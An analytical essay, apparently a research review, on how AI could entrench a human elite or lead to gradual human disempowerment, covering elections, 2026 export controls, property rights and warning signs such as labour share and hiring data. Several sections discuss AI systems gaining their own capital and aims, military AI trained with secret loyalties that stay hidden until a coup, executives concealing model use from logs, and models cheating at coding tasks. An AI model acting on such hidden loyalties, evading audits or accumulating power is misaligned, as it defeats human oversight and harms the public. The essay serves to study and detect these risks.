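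Unlike people in an experiment, real voters haven't agreed to talk with a chatbot about politics and can close the chat window. Many participants also had no strong opinion on the issues they discussed. People who had lost their income would presumably be harder to convince that they were better off. The bigger risk may be in technical questions, such as how much profit a company really makes or whether a tax would drive it abroad, because most voters have to rely on somebody's advice about them.

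The midterms offer little evidence either way. The industry's groups relied on ordinary campaign spending, which people could recognise as an interest group's. Hundreds of millions of people had access to a leading AI model by then, but this hadn't made them like data centres. A company that slanted its model's answers would be using a very different method, which researchers would find much harder to detect.

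### Elections that come too late

According to 80,000 Hours, AI progress could become so fast that election cycles are too slow to have much influence. In Laine's scenario, the robot workforce grows 1,500-fold between 2036 and 2040, a single presidential term. Voters who chose a president in 2036 because of robot policy would be choosing for an economy that no longer existed by the next election.

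Courts and constitutions can make the delay much longer. In 1894 Congress passed a 2% tax on high incomes, and the Supreme Court struck it down the following year. Supporters needed a constitutional amendment to bring it back, which took until 1913. That 18-year delay is longer than Laine's entire scenario. A wealth tax, or a law giving citizens a share of AI companies, could face a similar court challenge.

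Governments can act quickly when they want to, but usually through the executive rather than the legislature. Very fast change might therefore move power from voters to presidents before it moves any to companies.

Fear of a rival country could make voters put off their demands. Leading the Future's side argues that regulation helps China, and in the Apex story the same worry persuades people to accept a merger. *The Intelligence Curse* observes that a democracy at war must trade its people's welfare against its own survival. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945, but its voters removed Winston Churchill's government within three months of victory in Europe and chose one that built a welfare state. The delay did them no lasting harm, partly because the war ended and partly because the country had needed them to fight it. A race to build better AI might never end, and a country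 might not need its voters' help to compete in it.

So far the argument about China hasn't been very effective with the American public. Voters blocked data centres even though this slowed the US in its race with China.

### Voters who settle for a payment

The majority might win its payment and then lose interest in everything else. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and they have defended it. In 1999 more than four in five voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy became governor after promising larger dividends, including money withheld in earlier years. He then proposed deep cuts to the state university.

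This is a mild but real example of an election over handouts. Alaskans didn't become passive, and politicians who reduced the dividend took a serious risk, which counts against the fear that owners could easily cut payments while elections remain free. But the dividend also crowded out other issues, and a candidate for national office could offer people more money while leaving a small circle in control of the AI companies and the army. Most voters might be satisfied for years and would find out how much power they had given up only when they wanted something the circle didn't want to give.

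### The export controls of June 2026

The government's power over AI companies was much more visible in June 2026 than voters' power was in November. On 12 June, the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check people's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

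Anthropic and the government disagree about the reason for the directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details, but the company understood the concern to be about a way to get around Fable's safeguards. According to the statement, the company had seen the technique find only minor software flaws that other companies' models could also find. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the company's response to the government's concerns. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day.

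The government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. One of the world's most valuable companies obeyed a letter within hours, which is strong evidence that AI companies had not yet become too powerful for the state to control.

The order is weaker evidence that the public controls AI companies, because no voter or legislator had a say in it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system, under a framework that the administration hadn't published by October. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. An official who can close one company's product and leave a rival's alone could use that power to protect the public or to reward companies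 that support the president, and outsiders would struggle to tell which while the rules stayed secret. If the power were used to reward supporters, laws could lose their force because the executive had too much control over AI companies, rather than too little.

The episode also suggests how a government's control might weaken. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion piece for Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the order couldn't last because it deprived American defenders of a useful security tool while similar abilities remained available elsewhere. The piece treats the reversal as proof, but Anthropic had also agreed to extra safeguards, so the government may have got what it wanted.

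### What would change once labour had lost its value

Both tests took place in a country that still depended on people's work. American voters in 2026 still earned wages and paid most federal taxes. This gave them leverage that backed their votes, even though nobody had to mention it during the campaign.

The companies had barely begun to use their wealth. All the AI super PAC spending of the cycle came to about a tenth of 1% of what Anthropic raised in its share sale that same month. A hundred times the money might not have won, since more advertisements might have annoyed voters even further. But owners facing a 50% tax on nearly all the country's income would have far more at stake than they did in South Carolina, and they could spend the money on lawyers, lobbyists, news organisations and jobs for former officials as well as on campaigns. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million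 and says it is planning for 2028.

The government could also manage without Fable and Mythos for three weeks because it had alternatives. If one company's AI collected the taxes, flew the drones and ran the power grid, an order to switch it off would hurt the government first. The government would still have the legal right to give the order, but whether it dared to would depend on how many other suppliers it had and whether enough people still knew how to do the work.

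The vote would still have some value in such a country, because a majority could elect a government determined to tax the owners, and that government would have the legal authority to do so. But if the owners defied the law, the government would need machines that still followed it, because the people who had voted for it could no longer run the country without them.

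## Would the owners themselves stay in control?

The owners of AI would depend on the machines at least as much as a government would. A trillionaire with ten million robots couldn't run the factories by hand, or check more than a tiny part of what the robots did in a day. Most accounts of an entrenched elite still assume that whoever legally owns the machines can decide what they do.

Some writers expect the owners to lose control to the AI systems, while others expect a government or a rival group to take the owners' property. Still others think the systems would keep obeying their owners and the law, so an elite could keep its position for a very long time.

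Owning something and controlling it are already different. A worker with a pension fund owns tiny stakes in thousands of companies and has no real say in any of them, while Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta with less than a fifth of its shares. Owners can also hand over work without losing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. An owner whose AI managers faithfully pursue her aims is still powerful, even if she never looks at the accounts. She has lost her power if she can't find out what the AI managers are doing, or if they would ignore an order to stop.

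### Losing control without a rebellion

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to take it. People influence the economy, the state and culture partly by making choices, such as how to vote or what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on them. AI weakens the second kind of influence as it takes over the work.

Culture is the least obvious case. An idea used to spread only if people were willing to repeat it, so an ideology that ruined its followers ran out of people to spread it. AI systems could write books, make films and argue with each other about them, so an idea could keep spreading even if it ruined its human followers.

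Today, the economy, the state and culture also restrain each other. If a company poisons a river, newspapers report it and voters demand a law. If a government neglects its schools, employers who need educated staff complain. The paper warns that these corrections could weaken together. For instance, a state that depends on taxes from AI companies might hesitate to regulate them, while AI-made media might persuade the public that nothing is wrong.

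Owners could lose influence too, because they compete with each other. An owner who insists on understanding every big decision works more slowly than a rival who lets AI decide. The effect depends on how much supervision slows the growth of her wealth, which nobody knows. If it cut her growth from 10% a year to 9%, after 50 years she would still have 63% as much as a rival who started with the same amount. If it cut her growth to 5%, she would have only about a tenth as much.

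In Laine's scenario, the owners end up giving up control, even though researchers have learned to control AI's goals and each AI system follows its instructions. In 2037, American and Chinese weapons are already flying towards each other's bases on Mars when AI diplomats agree to divide the solar system between the two countries. By 2040, AI systems do even the executives' jobs, and people have little idea what is happening. A growing share of the world's output goes to projects with hardly any connection to what people want, but the owners barely notice because their measured wealth keeps rising. The instructions that bring the most power prevail over the others, which leads to an overall result that nobody chose.

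Laine thinks people probably couldn't dismantle the AI bureaucracies by then, but he doesn't describe anyone trying. An owner who is content to watch a number rise might still have power she hasn't tested.

In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (February 2026), Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, raised another possibility, that far more capable AI could change what people want. Economists usually take preferences as given. Kulveit compares humans dealing with such AI to a five-year-old, whose parents can often change what she wants just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. Owners in that position could give every order themselves and still want mostly what their AI had led them to want.

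### Why the aristocrats lost

The AI researcher Beren Millidge compares human owners to Europe's landed aristocracy in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay from January 2025. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the government. Factories and railways needed huge investments, so the aristocrats should have been ideally placed to profit from them. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance, in many countries without violence.

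Millidge thinks people who own all the capital when an AI economy begins could be overtaken, as landed aristocrats were when factories replaced land as the most valuable capital. Fortunes from the new industries soon dwarfed the old ones. Aristocrats couldn't easily have protected themselves by investing a little in everything, because most of the growth came from new firms.

Landlords also couldn't charge industrialists the full value of what they provided. A landlord knew roughly how much wheat a field would yield, so he could set a rent that took nearly all the surplus. But he didn't know how much a cotton mill would earn on the same land, so the mill's owner kept what it earned above the rent and reinvested it. Millidge expects AI systems to build up their own capital in a similar way. He also expects AI managers to know far more about their companies than the human shareholders do, which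 could leave the shareholders with little real power long before they lost their shares.

According to Millidge, even a 1% leak in each round of growth would eventually reduce the original owners' share to almost nothing. But the size of the leak matters a great deal. Suppose people start out owning everything, the economy doubles ten times to about a thousand times its original size, and each time AI systems keep a fixed part of the new wealth that people's capital produces.

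| Part of the new wealth that AI systems keep | Share of all capital that people still own |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 6% |

If owners failed to capture 1% of new value, the loss would hardly matter for a very long time. Millidge thinks established owners probably capture less than half of it today, and missing out on that much would be ruinous. But when aristocrats lost ground, their wealth went to other people. The law doesn't currently let an AI system own anything, so what one owner fails to collect usually goes to another person or company. For humans as a whole to lose out, AI systems would have to own property, hide it or spend it on their own aims.

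Some people want to let AI systems own property. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, discusses his case for this in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers companies run by AI systems and owned by humans, and suggests that an owner might sensibly pay the AI a salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. One of Kulveit's co-authors expects the first safeguard to fail will be the refusal to grant AI systems rights.

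A small stake could then grow large if AI systems reinvested more of their returns than people did. Suppose AI systems own 1% of all capital, earn 10% a year and reinvest everything, while people earn the same return but reinvest only half of it. The AI systems would own half of all capital after about 99 years. With a 30% return, it would take less than 40 years.

Readers of Millidge's essay disagreed about how well Europe's nobility kept its wealth. One observed that the nobles' heirs are still rich on average. Another replied that this overlooks the families who dropped out of the elite, since nobles made up about 2% of Europe's population in the 18th century and few of their descendants live off land now. Either way, the families that stayed rich lost the power to run their countries. Millidge expects something similar for humans, who might live far better than today while their share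 of the economy shrinks towards zero.

Another reader made the more serious objection that, if AI reliably serves its owners, the right comparison is an Industrial Revolution in which the industrialists and their workers were devoted to enriching the aristocrats. Millidge accepts that people could stay in charge of AI that strictly follows human instructions. But he doubts this would last, because he thinks somebody would eventually create AI with its own aims, by mistake or on purpose.

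### Who would enforce their property rights?

The owners might lose control to other people before they lost it to AI. Kulveit points out that a property right is often just a row in a database that a state or a company runs, and that the state's use of force ultimately protects that right. Rich people therefore rely on whoever commands that force. Foreign oil companies lost much of their property to governments in the 1970s. In 2003 Russia jailed Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then its richest man, and a state company ended up with the main part of his oil business.

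In *Dos Capital*, his January 2026 reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that democracy, if it survived, would tax or confiscate the most extreme fortunes. If it didn't survive, whoever had real control would decide what happened to those fortunes, and he thinks that by default this would be the AI systems. Groups with a lot of wealth and little power have often had their wealth taken. Mowshowitz thinks AI systems could take humans' wealth while still respecting each other's property.

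The technology analyst Ben Thompson raised similar doubts that month in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He finds it odd to imagine AI so capable yet still under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of it. If abundance did arrive, he expects society's understanding of property would change considerably, and he doubts it would matter who owned the robots if everyone had every material thing they wanted. But he doesn't explain who would make the owners accept a new understanding of property, since an owner with obedient robot guards could ignore a change in public opinion.

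Scott Alexander had raised a broader version of this objection a year earlier, in his reply to Laine on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks forecasts of permanent inequality project today's economic arrangements too far into the future. AI might change the world so much that property lost its meaning. The widest gap might also be between generations. If investments grew a thousandfold in the first year, somebody who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million, and people born centuries later might never catch up.

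Alexander takes most seriously the possibility that governments step in, which he finds "pretty likely". They could require AI to obey them over the companies that built it. If several companies and countries had strong AI, perhaps no single group would be powerful enough to overthrow the state. Voters who put up with billionaires for the sake of economic growth might also be less patient with "immortal unemployed plutocrats". But this outcome depends on voters still having a government that answers to them, which may not be true in the slow scenarios.

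A government that took the owners' property might become the new elite. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, a small committee controls the most powerful AI and outranks even the richest tycoons. *On owning galaxies*, a 2026 post, doubts that superintelligent AI would respect human property claims. In a discussion of that post, one reader said the committee in *AI 2027* had replaced the shareholders as barbarian lords once replaced the Roman patricians. One of the scenario's writers answered that some of the biggest shareholders might sit on the committee, so it would have its own reasons to keep money valuable.

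### Machines that obey

The same writer made a good case that ownership would last. AI companies already write specifications for how their models should behave, and the writer expects these to remain roughly the instructions an employer would give a good remote worker, which are to help the users, obey the law and defer to the company's board. The government would probably demand a say too. Superintelligent AI that followed such rules would help policymakers avoid disaster, and the existing economic order would carry over because hardly anyone would have the time or the motive to replace it.

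Others replied that current models cheat at programming tasks, which suggests that they haven't absorbed the rules. The writer agreed that the models are far from perfect, but argued that if humanity survives, somebody must have found a training method that works, and it could well be this one. That is reasonable, but the argument then only covers what would happen if researchers succeeded.

The most detailed reply to Kulveit's paper is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as very rough notes. Davidson, who also wrote about coups with Hadshar, agrees that most people could lose their influence. But he doesn't see why the elite would lose theirs unless AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers didn't intend. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition from new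 copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. People with money would also still decide which films, ideas and AI companions succeed, because they would be the customers.

Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the top leaders would lose power. A few dozen people might run the main AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. With truthful AI advisers, they would know if they were about to lose everything to competition, and a group that small should be able to make a deal. Davidson thinks there are coherent scenarios in which everybody loses power even though AI is aligned, but he guesses that they are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

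*Also very rough response*, a rebuttal from the paper's side, questions whether formal power would continue to mean real power. The British King has kept his title and a great deal of money, but governments do many things in his name that he doesn't decide. However, the monarchy lost its power to ministers and a Parliament that wanted it and would resist if he tried to take it back. If an owner's AI doesn't seek power and will follow a new order at any time, she is in a much stronger position than the King.

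One commenter on Kulveit's paper argued that an AI system that faithfully serves a person's preferences won't make that person any wiser. An owner may not want her AI to try to change her beliefs or warn her about distant risks. If it respects those wishes, she could drift into a situation she would have hated, even though it obeyed her perfectly.

Another commenter asked for a believable story in which the shareholders lose their purchasing power, and wondered why no politician would win by campaigning against a government that built golden statues to AI gods while people starved. Davidson tries to supply such a story. In it, about 20 companies in several parts of the world build leading AI systems, and hundreds of others adapt them for customers. Those who let AI pursue its own aims some of the time gain an advantage over their rivals. They adopt beliefs that justify this and choose AI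 products that play down the danger. More sensible people keep investing but become a shrinking minority.

He found this more convincing than he had expected, though it requires AI to stay somewhat misaligned for years. Davidson doubts this would last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment in the meantime. He also thinks people could respond as the problem became visible. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that the gradual scenarios also assume AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose influence. Governments and markets that had stopped working properly might struggle to build the chips and power stations that AI needs.

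Davidson's argument is more convincing for a president or a founder with a controlling stake than for everyone else who owns AI capital. A few dozen leaders might coordinate, but millions of ordinary shareholders would find it much harder. They could keep receiving dividends only if the people in control allowed it, so they would depend on the law as much as people with no shares. *How to Count AIs* relies on humans keeping the power to vote and to regulate AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which is pessimistic about lasting cooperation between people and much more capable AI, accepts that laws would protect people if they remained binding after people had lost their leverage. Neither Davidson nor his critics can point to a case in which a whole population lost its leverage and the laws protecting it remained binding.

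### How long would the elite last?

If AI systems gradually take over from their owners, rule by a human elite would be temporary, but it could last a long time. Millidge expects the transition to take many decades or even centuries, so several generations could live under the elite before it lost power, and the public wouldn't get that power back. If a government or a rival takes the owners' property instead, other people replace them at the top, and the public benefits only if it can still remove those people.

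Obedient machines could make an elite last much longer than any in the past. They would help their owners keep their fortunes intact and give them loyal guards, which aristocrats could never count on. So although research that makes AI more obedient reduces the risk that everyone loses control of AI, it could also remove some of the ways elites have usually fallen.

Whether the owners stay in control depends on whom the AI obeys. Alexander suggested in January 2025 that somebody in government should check whether AI companies' specifications tell models to side with the company or the state in a conflict. He thought a polite letter from the White House could get a company to change its specification while the stakes still seemed low. That would protect the government from the companies, but the public would still be at risk. An AI system that obeyed whoever held office could help a president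 stay there after losing an election, unless it gave priority to the laws that require the president to leave.

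## What warning signs would show it, compared with a sudden seizure?

Outsiders would struggle to find out whom an AI system obeys, but they can look up where a government gets its money. If AI replaces workers and the state comes to depend on AI's owners for revenue, tax records, wage statistics and school budgets should all change. Governments publish most of these figures, but they are hard to interpret because they also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

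The warning signs of a sudden seizure would be different, such as a new rule about who commands the army's drones. They would be easier to interpret, but few people could see them, and perhaps only days before a coup.

### The revenue test

Drago and Laine propose the most specific test of gradual entrenchment, which is whether a state relies on company taxes as heavily as Norway (about 30% of revenue) or Saudi Arabia (75%) relies on oil. Company taxes averaged 11.5% of revenue across OECD countries in 2022.

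The test measures what a government depends on, which is a poor guide to how it treats people. By *The Intelligence Curse*'s own figures, the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, nearly the same share as Norway gets from oil. Yet almost three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

The oil figures also vary from year to year. Saudi Arabia's share had fallen to about 60% by 2024. The Norwegian state's income from oil and gas rose more than tenfold between 2020 and 2022, largely because Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up the price of gas, and then fell by almost half. Norway's schools and elections changed little during these swings, so an average over several years would be a better guide than any single year.

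The United States is far below the threshold. In the 2024 fiscal year, corporate tax from all companies brought in about 11% of federal revenue, while individual income tax and payroll taxes brought in more than 80%. But the corporate figure could stay low even if the government came to depend on AI wealth. Companies pay this tax on their profits, so one that spends all its income on new data centres may owe very little. Its shareholders pay tax when they receive dividends or sell shares, but that counts as individual income tax, as does the tax on wages.

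An invented example shows why this matters. Two countries each raise 100 in tax:

| Source of revenue | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Company profits | 30 | 30 |
| Wages, and what workers buy | 65 | 15 |
| Owners' dividends, share sales and spending | 5 | 55 |

Countries A and B both get 30% of their revenue from companies, so they score the same on Drago and Laine's test. If everybody stopped working, A would lose 65% of its revenue and B would lose 15%. The slow scenarios are about countries like B, so a better test would be how much revenue a government would lose if wages disappeared. American tax records already separate wages from investment income, although the detailed figures come out about two years late.

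### Would the test misfire in Ireland?

Ireland's government relies heavily on a few foreign technology and drug companies for tax revenue. In 2022, corporation tax made up about 27% of its tax revenue, excluding social insurance, and ten companies paid more than half of that corporation tax. The 27% share is much closer to Norway's than to the OECD average.

Drago and Laine mean only taxes on AI companies and on businesses that use AI, whereas most of Ireland's corporate tax in 2022 came from software, phones, advertising and medicines. But once nearly every large company uses AI, that distinction will exclude hardly anyone, and the test will be how much a government relies on corporate tax.

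Ireland would wrongly appear to have a government that neglects its people. Irish voters regularly change their government, and a large share of young people go to university. Foreign companies supported by the state's investment agency employ about 300,000 people there, who pay income tax too. Many of these companies came partly because of the educated workforce, so the state has good reason to keep paying for schools. It has also started saving some of the tax revenue in a national fund, as Norway does.

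The reading is more accurate as a sign of dependence. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, or about €2,700 for every resident. The Irish government fought the order in court alongside Apple for eight years and lost in 2024. It said that Apple had received no special treatment and that the Commission was interfering with Ireland's right to set its own taxes. The decision to fight may have benefited Ireland financially, since it collected far more than €13 billion from multinationals in those years. Still, a few large taxpayers can influence a government's policy long before the government stops needing everyone else.

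A threshold of 30% would therefore give false alarms unless it came with a second condition, such as that the companies paying the tax employ few of the country's people. Ireland's employ many, but a data centre that pays the same tax might employ a few dozen technicians.

### Workers' share of income

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay fell to 49.6% of American gross domestic income, the total that people and companies earn from producing the country's output. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half.

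The official annual figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*:

| Year | Employees' pay as a share of gross domestic income |
|---|---|
| 1929 | 49.5% |
| 1970 (the peak) | 58.4% |
| 2000 | 56.6% |
| 2020 | 54.6% |
| 2022 | 51.7% |
| 2025 | 50.9% |

Most of the decline happened before companies could have replaced many people with generative AI. The share fell by 6.7 points between 1970 and 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and has fallen by another 2.1 since then. The decline since 2022 is much faster than the long-run trend, but slower than the 2.9-point fall between 2020 and 2022, as the economy recovered from the pandemic.

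The first estimates are also unreliable. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first put the 2024 share at 51.9% and later revised it to 51.4%. An upward revision of the same size would lift the latest figure back above half.

Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) overstates the coverage of its data series, which leaves out self-employed people. Far more Americans had their own farms and shops in 1929, so that year's figure is low partly because fewer people were employees. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that a separate Bureau of Labor Statistics measure, which includes an estimate for the self-employed, stood at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. That was the lowest since the series began in 1947 and well below the 63.9% of early 2000. Workers' share is unusually low by both measures.

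Data on workers' share of income don't show why it has fallen. A report carried by GDN Online attributes the decades-long fall partly to weaker unions and globalisation. The economist Gregory Daco, interviewed by Fortune for *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), thinks most of the recent productivity gains came too early for AI to have caused them.

Workers' share of income also depends on how income is measured. Employees' pay was $15.8 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, or 62% of the national income of $25.6 trillion (Federal Reserve, 2026). That is about ten points higher than their share of gross domestic income, mainly because national income leaves out the value that buildings and machines lose each year. AI could widen this gap because its chips go out of date quickly. Suppose a country earns 100, of which 50 goes to workers, 15 replaces worn-out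 equipment and 35 goes to owners. If replacing equipment then costs 20 and total income rises to 105, workers' share of the total falls from 50% to under 48%, even though workers still receive 50 and owners 35. A fall in workers' share of both measures is therefore better evidence of entrenchment than a fall in their share of gross income alone.

### Are companies still hiring beginners?

In Drago and Laine's pyramid replacement, entry-level hiring weakens first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, using payroll records from the American company ADP. It follows a fixed group of firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranks occupations by how much of their work language models could help with or do.

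Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). About half of this gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so the 19% figure overstates the loss for young workers as a whole, whose total employment fell by about 2%.

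Some details fit the slow scenario well. The gap was 15% a year earlier. It comes mostly from companies hiring fewer young people, as Laine's story predicts, and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them. Older workers show no comparable gap. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. It shrinks when they account for how much education each job requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. Their sample also contains few very small firms. Employment across all ages grew by about 6%, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

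*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), found a similar drop in hiring on permanent contracts in France, but fewer of these contracts were ending too. By March 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, hiring of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, while contract endings had fallen by 23% and 6%. At the rates for the most exposed occupations, a firm with 100 young employees that used to lose and replace 20 a year would now lose about 15.4 and hire 14.4, so it would shrink by only one person a year.

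Companies may be hiring less partly because fewer people are leaving, or people may be staying because fewer companies are hiring. Either way, young people without a job yet are worse off. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI heavily and other firms.

In Canada, by contrast, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs AI could most easily take over, according to a Statistics Canada study described in CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The rate for coding-heavy jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% during the pandemic, when firms may have hired too many people. The agency's earlier study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found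 that employment had generally grown whether or not jobs were exposed to AI.

The Bank of Canada looked at unemployed people and found a less reassuring result. Since 2019, unemployed people have had more and more trouble getting jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with less exposed ones. People already in the highly exposed jobs have been no more likely than others to leave or lose them. Part of that period came before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

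Employers have reasons other than AI to avoid beginners. Dobson's *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (2026) reports research suggesting that working from home makes young people less attractive to hire, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap after accounting for remote work. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), by DG Trésor, part of the French finance ministry, notes that some companies blame AI for job cuts they wanted to make anyway, so their explanations aren't much help. DG Trésor thinks it is too early to determine AI's total effect on employment.

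If pyramid replacement is happening, the gap should also spread to workers in their late twenties, then their thirties, as companies stop hiring at the next level up. That spread would be harder to explain in other ways, but it hadn't happened by June 2026. A gap that stayed among beginners for ten years would fit Laine's story of protected office workers better, or might just mean that companies had changed how they train people.

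### Mobility, schools and computing power

Social mobility is close to the centre of Drago and Laine's argument, but it would be a poor warning sign because it takes too long to measure. The economist Raj Chetty and his colleagues found that about 90% of American children born in 1940 went on to earn more than their parents, compared with about half of those born in 1980. They measured this at around age 30, so someone who is 22 and can't find a job in 2026 wouldn't be counted until about 2034, when robots in Laine's scenario can already do most manual work. Mobility also fell a long way before AI, so a further fall could have other causes.

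Changes in school and health care budgets become visible sooner, within a year or two. But a country may spend less on schools because it has fewer children, or because AI tutors are cheap and good. A rise in spending could also mislead. If a government's revenue triples and it spends 20% more on schools, the pupils may be better off while their share of the country's wealth shrinks. An early warning might be a government that cuts training for young adults but keeps funding hospitals, which the rich and the old also use. Even that could happen just because older people vote more.

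Competition authorities measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. American guidelines from 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google split their two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity equally and everyone else were tiny, the score would be about 1,480, below that threshold. In the Apex story, the merged company's 60% share would contribute 3,600 by itself.

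This number is useful for reviewing mergers, but it wasn't designed to measure political power. Three companies that fight each other in court would score the same as three with the same market shares that lobby together. Estimates of who has which chips are also rough, and a company's share may overstate its control over AI if it rents most of its chips to others.

### Who is keeping track?

Some regular monitoring has begun. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the AI Economic Indicators, a public set of measures from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. It includes a Canaries Dashboard that will update the paper's main results every month. The Anthropic Economic Index, which began in 2025, tracks what kinds of work people ask Claude to do and whether they have it do a task for them or help them with it. Brynjolfsson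 and colleagues rely on the index to separate those two uses. The index covers only Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic collects the data itself.

In an interview with Forethought, Trammell discussed a more direct measure of whether capital is becoming able to reproduce itself. One could add up the wages paid at every stage of building a robot or a data centre, including mining, chipmaking and transport. If wages made up $40 of every $100 spent, machines would still depend heavily on people. If wages fell to $5, machines could multiply almost without workers, even though most of the economy might still look normal. This would give an earlier warning than the labour share, which also includes the wages of teachers, waiters and nurses.

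None of these measures covers political influence. The V-Dem project at the University of Gothenburg asks experts to score almost every country's democracy each year, so it could help show whether voters can still remove their leaders. But in Hadshar's election sketch, elections are free and the candidates all suit the same companies, so experts might not notice much change from one year to the next.

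### What a planned coup might give away

A changed command structure, a secret loyalty and a hack would each leave different evidence, though a successful hack might leave none until the machines acted.

A new rule might let a president send orders straight to armed drones, bypassing officers who could refuse. Such a rule would probably leave a written record. Commanders have a plausible reason to want it, because a human chain of command may be too slow for a battle between drones. A rule that gave the president direct control only of forces stationed at home would be more suspicious.

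Training an AI system to obey one person would be ordinary for a private assistant but suspicious for a military system, since soldiers normally swear loyalty to a constitution or a country. The developers would know about the training, and auditors might find out if they could read the training instructions. A secret loyalty might not appear in any written instruction, so auditors would have to test the model's behaviour, and the model could behave well until somebody needed its loyalty.

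Use of an AI company's models that nobody can account for would be a sign of a plot. The existence of a secret model is not enough, because AI companies already use some models they haven't released. If a company could run a million copies of its best model and a few executives took a tenth of them for an unrecorded project, they would have 100,000 AI workers, nearly as many workers as the Manhattan Project had at its peak. The company's security staff could see this in its computer logs within days, unless the executives also controlled the logs.

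Dismissing the auditors might be the only one of these signs that the public could see. Companies also have disputes with auditors over money and confidentiality, so a dismissal would be much more worrying if access to the strongest models narrowed in the same month.

South Korea shows how people can misjudge such signs even when they are public. In August 2024, opposition politicians warned that President Yoon Suk Yeol was putting loyal associates in charge of defence so that he could declare martial law. His office called this a baseless conspiracy theory. Presidents often appoint their friends, and many people didn't believe the warning. More than three months later, on the night of 3 December, Yoon declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Legislators voted to overturn the declaration about two and a half hours later.

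### Comparing the signs

| Sign | Who can see it | How soon it would show | How often it would be a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State revenue | Anyone | Within a year or two of the change | Often, because of high profits, resource prices or tax havens |
| Labour share | Anyone | Within months, with later revisions | Very often, because of trade, weaker unions or the business cycle |
| Entry-level hiring | Researchers with payroll data | Within months | Often, because of interest rates, remote work or earlier over-hiring |
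| Social mobility | Researchers with tax records | After a decade or more | Often, because of slow growth |
| School and health spending | Anyone | Within a year or two | Often, because of changes in population or costs |
| Concentration of computing power | Companies; outsiders can only estimate | Within months | Often, because large data centres are cheaper to run |
| Changed military command rules | Officers, officials and some legislators | Weeks or months before a coup | Sometimes, because weapons are getting faster |
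| Military AI trained to obey one person | Developers, and auditors with full access | Possibly only during a coup | Seldom |
| Unexplained use of unreleased models | A company's security staff | Within days | Sometimes, because of secret but lawful research |
| Removal of auditors | The auditors, and the public if they speak out | The same day | Often, because of ordinary disputes |

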